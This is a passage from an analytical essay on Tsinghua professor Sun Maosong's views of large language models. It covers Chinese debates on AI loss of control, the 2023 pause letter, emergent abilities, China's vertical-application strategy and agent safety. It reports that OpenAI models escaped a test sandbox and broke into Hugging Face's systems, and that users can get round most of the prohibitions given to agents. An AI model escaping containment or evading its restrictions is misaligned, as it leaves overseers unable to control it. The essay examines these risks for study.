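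Some Chinese researchers distinguished between these problems before ChatGPT existed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, named three sources of danger: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. But *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua's centre for international security (CISS), still found no established Chinese definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. In general use, according to the glossary, the word covers both a thing that fails to follow rules or human wishes and people who lose command of it. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that by September 2026 an official of China's internet regulator was listing unstable, unreliable output and extreme loss of control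 as separate risks.

Sun said in 2023 that it was unclear how ChatGPT works. This supports only the claim about unpredictable output, and only indirectly, since he was explaining why science mattered. The joint paper goes further by mentioning that harmful content can be coaxed out of a model despite the rules, which is a case of unreliable steering. Neither source supports the idea of a system that acts against human direction. The harm in the joint paper comes about through people, who believe false text, lose work, concentrate ownership or spread propaganda.

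Others thought the same ignorance justified a pause or restrictions. I-AIIG's *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, asked Microsoft whether its system had goals of its own. By Russell's account, the company said it had no idea, and he concluded that developers should pause. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, told Guo (2024), in *Expert: Internal causal mechanism of large AI models is a 'black box'*, that a model whose workings were hidden might act against human beings and so needed restrictions. Liang had sounded calmer in Wenhui Daily ten months earlier, when he compared AI rules to the brakes and airbags added to cars. CGTN, the broadcaster that published Guo's item, summarised his later view in a few lines, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed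 his mind.

Not understanding the mechanism means that harmful goals are possible, but it doesn't make them likely. The case for a pause needs a further claim, such as that the damage would be too great or too hard to reverse to risk testing whether it would happen. Sun is not on record as making such a claim.

### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in late March 2023 asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. Yann LeCun, another founder, opposed the letter.

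South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported why several people in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the letter. It does not name Sun. One signatory hoped for better coordination among large companies but disagreed with parts of the letter. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong said his university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy. "We're not banning this forever," he said. Chen, Liu and Sun described this kind of temporary measure a few months later. In a China Daily opinion article, one writer was more alarmed and called a pause the only way to keep high-tech systems from "becoming uncontrollable". The writer linked this to human survival, so "uncontrollable" probably meant more than giving wrong answers.

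No comment by Sun on the letter can be traced from 2023 or 2024. The joint paper doesn't mention it, and its passage on bans is about using ChatGPT, whereas the letter concerned training its successors, so a person could oppose such bans and still support a pause in training. The paper's call for a Chinese model of ChatGPT's class is also compatible with the letter, which proposed a ceiling of GPT-4, a stronger model. A pause would even have given Chinese developers time to catch up. Still, the paper's authors wanted faster work on basic models, so they are unlikely to have wanted everyone to slow down, and the best guess is that they were closer to the letter's opponents.

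### Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao

Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter and defended it in an interview with Shen Qiusha for Wenhui Daily on 12 May 2023. He thought generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. Companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought a pause was necessary but doubted that six months would be enough to think the risks through and guard against them.

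Zeng called the models of 2023 information-processing tools that only appeared intelligent, and said they had no real understanding and could not bear responsibility. He worried that people would put them in positions of responsibility anyway, and that easily produced fabrications would destroy trust. His position is close in substance to the joint paper's. Zeng and the three authors all wanted legal rules combined with technical safeguards. They differed mainly over timing, because Zeng wanted developers to wait while the safeguards caught up.

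Zeng has since become more worried about the systems themselves. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at a meeting in Washington chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that he and the other speakers called it plausible that advanced AI could become uncontrollable. That July he told a forum in Beijing that his team had catalogued 176 types of harmful human behaviour and had so far found fewer than 30 in large models. China News Service reported his conclusion that many risks had yet to surface. The count doesn't establish this, because some of the remaining types may never appear in a model, but it does suggest that testing only for faults already seen could miss many others.

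Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, gave a more theoretical reason for concern in July 2025. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list, has such guarantees. Mathematicians can prove that it puts every possible list in order and that it needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items. No such proof exists for a language model, and for most requests nobody can even define precisely what a correct answer would be.

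The argument about the missing guarantee concerns unpredictable output, and it is close to Sun's complaint that the mechanism is unexplained. A proof would settle what Sun wanted science to explain, at least for the behaviour it covered. In the same interview, Yao attributed to "several experts" the view that people might struggle to control an AI smarter than themselves, but he had already endorsed that concern in a joint text. In September 2024 he was among the scientists in Venice who agreed a statement that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this did not yet exist (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品* (2024)). Yao's signed position therefore covers AI acting against human direction, which Sun's does not.

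### The worry in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had admitted that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. China News Service called this 失控 (loss of control) and took it as evidence of unknown risks in advanced models. The models crossed a boundary that engineers had set, so it was a failure of control in more than Zhang's sense. It is less clear whether they acted against their instructions, because the agency's article doesn't describe the task. A model could break out just to finish its assignment, which would be dangerous but wouldn't require it to have a goal of its own.

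Misuse of models, the main concern of the joint paper, had also become more pressing. In April 2026 Yao and other scientists met in London to discuss attacks carried out with AI. They warned in a joint statement that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

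Greater ability also raises the danger from a model's own aims, even if those aims get no worse. Roughly, the risk is the chance that a model has harmful aims multiplied by the chance that it could then cause a catastrophe. With invented figures of 10% and 0.1%, the risk is 0.01%. If a later model is just as likely to have harmful aims but has a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1%, a hundred times higher.

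The escape from OpenAI's test environment also raises doubts about the remedies that Chen, Liu and Sun proposed. Testing a model's behaviour is safe only if the model stays inside the test environment, and for constraints to be useful, someone must be able to tell whether they have worked. At the Beijing forum where Zeng spoke in July, several researchers thought absolute safety was hard to achieve. According to China News Service, they wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible and build defences that people can control.

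## 2025 and 2026: from explaining models to putting them to work

Sun gave his longest traceable account of large models at MEET2026, an industry conference hosted by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). He cited a newspaper article of 3 November and described ChatGPT as about three years old, which puts the talk in late 2025. QbitAI edited the speech for publication. The English version, *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong*, is a rewrite on another website. Its editor added first-person comments about compliance and governance that readers can easily mistake for Sun's. The remark that fear of missing out drives model makers comes from the outlet's introduction, not from Sun.

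In 2023 Sun wanted a scientific explanation of why ChatGPT works. At MEET2026 he still saw none, but he treated the lack of one as something companies had to plan around. He said that as models and data grow, abilities emerge, and "you never know when or why it suddenly takes off". He called this the most charming and most perplexing feature of large models.

Sun was impressed by what the models could already do. He estimated that top human experts would score about five points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions whose answers are not online, and that the best models would score thirty or forty. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the questions cover too many subjects for any single expert to do well. He expected that within a few years machines would be able to pass any exam with standard answers.

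Sun was much more doubtful about machines that act in the physical world. He argued that next-token prediction suits language because a sentence is a sequence of separate units with fairly clear meanings. An image has no such units, since a three-by-three block of black pixels could belong to a coat, the corner of a desk or an icon on a screen. Video adds time, and a robot also has to act in three dimensions. He therefore thought it impossible that within five years a humanoid robot could carry out fairly complex, open-ended tasks on its own, such as caring for an elderly person at home.

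Several people who build robots are similarly cautious, although they would profit from optimism. Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market could be anywhere from two years to a decade away* (2026) quotes Chen Jianyu, founder of Robot Era, who expected commercial viability to take another five to ten years. Shao Hao, chief scientist of the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, predicted that a breakthrough would take ten years, because robot data has more than 60 dimensions and nobody can collect it cheaply in bulk. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of Unitree's head in August 2026, the week the company's shares rose 460% on their stock-market debut. Sun allowed that robots might gain more freedom even in fairly open settings if abilities emerged again. This exception makes his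 forecast hard to refute, since he could count an early success as emergence.

### Why gains can look sudden

Suppose an agent, a system in which a model plans a task and carries it out in steps using software tools, has to arrange an export shipment. The job takes 20 steps, such as reading the order, checking the stock, comparing carriers and filling in the customs form. If one wrong step ruins the job and errors are independent, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

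| Success rate per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises steadily from 90% to 99%, it goes from failing nearly every shipment to completing most of them. This would look like a breakthrough to the company using it, but an engineer who had measured single steps would have expected it.

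In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that much reported emergence arises this way. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

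Later work showed that the choice of measure doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and plotted their test scores against prediction error instead of size. On some tests, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the models scored no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain value, and then their scores rose. On the multiple-choice tests, this threshold remained even when they used measures that change gradually. Developers normally discover such a threshold only when a model crosses it.

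In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and extrapolated from those results. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would emerge in a model trained with up to four times as much computation. Sun's claim that nobody can know in advance is therefore too strong for some abilities, but about right for a company planning several model generations ahead.

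Real agents can also notice mistakes and try again, which the simple calculation leaves out. If a checking program catches four out of five errors and the agent then gets those steps right, a 90% success rate per step becomes 98%, and the shipment succeeds 67% of the time instead of 12%. Such checks are easiest to build in a narrow field, where a program can compare a customs code with the official list. This is a good technical argument for vertical applications, and it holds even without a better general model.

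### The cost of keeping up

The article Sun cited, from the French daily *Les Echos*, was about Wall Street's nervousness over AI spending. According to the article, OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and planned to reach 250 by 2033, at a cost of up to 10 trillion dollars, not including electricity. Sun compared the planned capacity to the output of 250 nuclear reactors and called the plan aggressively risky.

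Sun argued that every information system tends to saturate, after which more money brings little improvement. A company that keeps spending may leave its competitors far behind if a new ability emerges before then, but otherwise it loses the money. He concluded that China needed a few very well-funded teams to follow the frontier, while most companies should build vertical applications. He summed this up with a classical maxim, 致广大而尽精微, translated in the English version as "Embrace the broad, master the detailed". For most companies the advice holds however likely new abilities are to emerge, because they couldn't afford the investment.

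Sun didn't present applications as the easy option, since off-the-shelf models might not work in a given industry and some industries might need new algorithms. In *面向数智商务的大模型垂域化关键技术研究*, a review of how developers adapt large models to commerce, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found obstacles at almost every stage, from allocating computing power to managing data and fitting the base model to the task. A company that adapts a model to one industry still needs chips, though far fewer than one that trains a general-purpose model.

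Sun thought China could beat the United States in applications because it had a strong industrial base, many places to use AI, and a clever, hard-working workforce. Embracing the broad, he said, depended on whether Chinese education could produce people capable of wholly original work, a question the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen had famously asked. Sun suggested perfecting applications first and returning to that problem later. This reverses the order of his 2023 advice, in which basic science was the ultimate key. The two positions are consistent only if work on applications produces some of the new science, and his remark about new algorithms suggests he hoped it would.

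Some researchers outside China also expect less from making models larger. In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Wang, Li and Xu (2025) argued that building ever larger models faces inherent bottlenecks and that future progress will come from smaller models and from many systems working together. They made a case about the field's direction but didn't show that scaling has stopped working, and American developers continued to make large gains in 2026, including in mathematics.

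### The talk at Wuzhen

On 4 November 2026 Sun spoke in Wuzhen during the World Internet Conference, at an event that Wanlian Yida (万联易达) held with *China's Famous Brands*, a Xinhua magazine. Wanlian Yida promotes an "industrial agent internet". *孙茂松：AI赋能生产性服务，拥有巨大的场景创新空间* (中华网, 2026) is the only traceable account of the speech, and it is promotional. It praises the company's approach in the middle of Sun's argument and ends by warning investors not to trade on the article.

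According to the article, Sun described two national routes. The American route is 顶天, "reaching the sky", in which companies keep adding computing power to push the limits of what models can do. He mentioned one company that planned to spend about 100 billion dollars on computing centres and another that wanted to put data centres in orbit. The Chinese route is 立地, "standing on the ground", and relies on what he called the world's most complete industrial system. He said China did not need to compete directly with the United States at the same scale of computing.

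Sun wanted to apply AI to producer services, which businesses sell to other businesses, such as design, logistics, testing and finance. China's statistics bureau divides them into 171 small classes. He proposed that developers first build a specialist model for a field and then use it to build agents for particular jobs, rather than putting a general model straight into each class. He thought this plan would have been premature a year earlier, but that progress in models and in cooperation between agents had since made it practical.

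The article gives three steps for carrying it out:

1. Develop specialist models one field at a time, with complete, high-quality data. Sun called data the "moat" that keeps competitors out.
2. Connect these into a network, starting with a few key capabilities and difficult industries.
3. Build a service layer between companies in a supply chain that combines data, models and human experts. He called this the goal for the next few years, and said people who understood both AI and an industry were the scarcest resource.

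The count of 171 classes reflects how varied the sector is, but it is a poor measure of demand. The bureau drew up the classes in 2019 for economic statistics, and a class may contain much work that agents can do or hardly any. The plan also follows government policy closely. *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, a Bank of China study (Xu Tianyi, 2025), cites a State Council document from that year calling for AI to be combined with every part of the economy. Sun had recommended vertical applications since 2023, so he may well have reached the same view independently. Still, wide agreement among Chinese institutions is weak evidence that the strategy will work.

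Sun said that success in these services would form "a kind of strategic hedge" (某种战略对冲) against the American route. If scaling stalls, American companies will have paid for capacity that adds little, while Chinese companies will have working products. But if scaling continues, a general model may become good enough at arranging freight to make a specialist model unnecessary. China would still have its data and customers, but its specialist models would lose much of their value. The well-funded frontier teams that Sun asked for at MEET2026 would prepare China for that second case. The Wuzhen article doesn't mention them, and it is unclear whether Sun or the writer left them out.

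### Chinese general models and the shortage of chips

The two national routes overlap, since China also competes in general models and American companies also put AI to work in particular industries. At the end of 2026 the strongest models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best open-weight general models, which anyone can download and adapt, were Chinese. American companies use them too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and called them good, fast and cheap.

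This partly supports Sun. At MEET2026 he regarded open general models as the foundation Chinese companies could build on. But an American logistics company can download the same models, so Chinese companies have an advantage only where they have better data, lower costs or closer ties to the factories. The strategy also depends on a few Chinese developers continuing to release good general models.

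Sun considered the gap between Chinese and American models small in late 2025. 东吴证券 (2026), a Chinese broker, put it at six to nine months that January. Around the same time Tang Jie, whose company Zhipu had just listed in Hong Kong, warned that the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang was responding to enthusiasm about Chinese open models, whose success among open models is a poor measure of how far they trail closed American ones. By the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. A lag of that length hardly matters for many jobs in Sun's 171 classes, but it matters more in fields such as cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

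Computing power is the main constraint. American export controls, introduced in October 2022, cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's best chips, and replacing them requires adapting software as well as manufacturing new chips. In early 2025, TMTPost's *China's Large AI Models Likely to Lead the World* reported that Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expected that moving software written for Nvidia chips to Chinese systems might take years. Funding is also more limited, even for the most successful companies. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 7.4 billion dollars, in its first outside funding round in July 2026, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, and a national AI investment fund also took part. The whole round was about 7% of what Sun said one American project would cost.

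Greater efficiency makes up for some of this. The "densing law", by which the required model size halves every 3.5 months, is based on open-source models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University. If it holds, a team can match a seven-month-old American model with a quarter of its parameters. But American companies can use the same methods and still have more chips, so efficiency makes following them cheaper but may not close the gap.

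Longport, an investment site, summarised the industry's view as giving China no more than a 20% chance of leading in a new kind of AI, because American spending on basic research was "several orders of magnitude" higher. That would mean at least a hundredfold, which is hard to believe for the two countries as a whole. Still, if the chance is that low, Sun's proposal to postpone original research is riskier.

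### Agents that hand work to one another

No warning about the safety of agents in either talk can be traced to Sun. The Wuzhen article describes AI as having reached a stage of "reliable" deployment but gives no error rate, and the safety remarks in the English version of the MEET2026 talk come from its editor. His comments on DeepSeek are brief and concern China's progress. Editors may have left out any remarks he made on safety, but others in China were discussing the subject in detail that year.

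At a Shanghai forum in September 2026, an executive of the payments company Ant Group described a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. Wei Tao, Ant's chief technology security officer, warned that even a 2% rate of wrong decisions would accumulate into irreparable damage. He also cited research in which users could get round about 80% of the prohibitions given to agents in ordinary language. Zhang Yuting (2026) reported the discussion in 南方都市报's *如何管行为、管关系？*. Ant helped organise the forum and is working on agent security, so it gains from such worries, but Wei's first point is supported by the way small error rates compound over long tasks.

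The second of Sun's three steps, connecting specialist systems into a network, could also let errors spread between companies. A freight agent might accept a wrong weight from another company's warehouse agent and pass it to a third company's customs agent. Ant's head of agent security said the industry had yet to solve this problem, or how agents from different companies should identify one another. Chen Liang, a law professor in Chongqing, proposed that liability should fall on whoever controlled the system's goals and limits, could have prevented the harm, or profited from the action. In the freight example, each of these criteria could apply to a different company.

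Human experts, whom Sun included in his third step, could catch some of these errors if they had time to check and the authority to stop the process. Several specialists at the World AI Conference that July wanted checks throughout an agent's operation, including control of its permissions, records of its actions and alarms for unusual behaviour. Guan Jiahao (2026), covering the conference in 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速*, also spoke to Yunji, which supplies robots to hotels. Its customers used to ask mainly about data leaks, but now they also wanted to know whether they could trace a fault and why the AI had made a decision. With good records, they can trace a fault, but understanding a decision may require the kind of explanation that Sun asked for in 2023.
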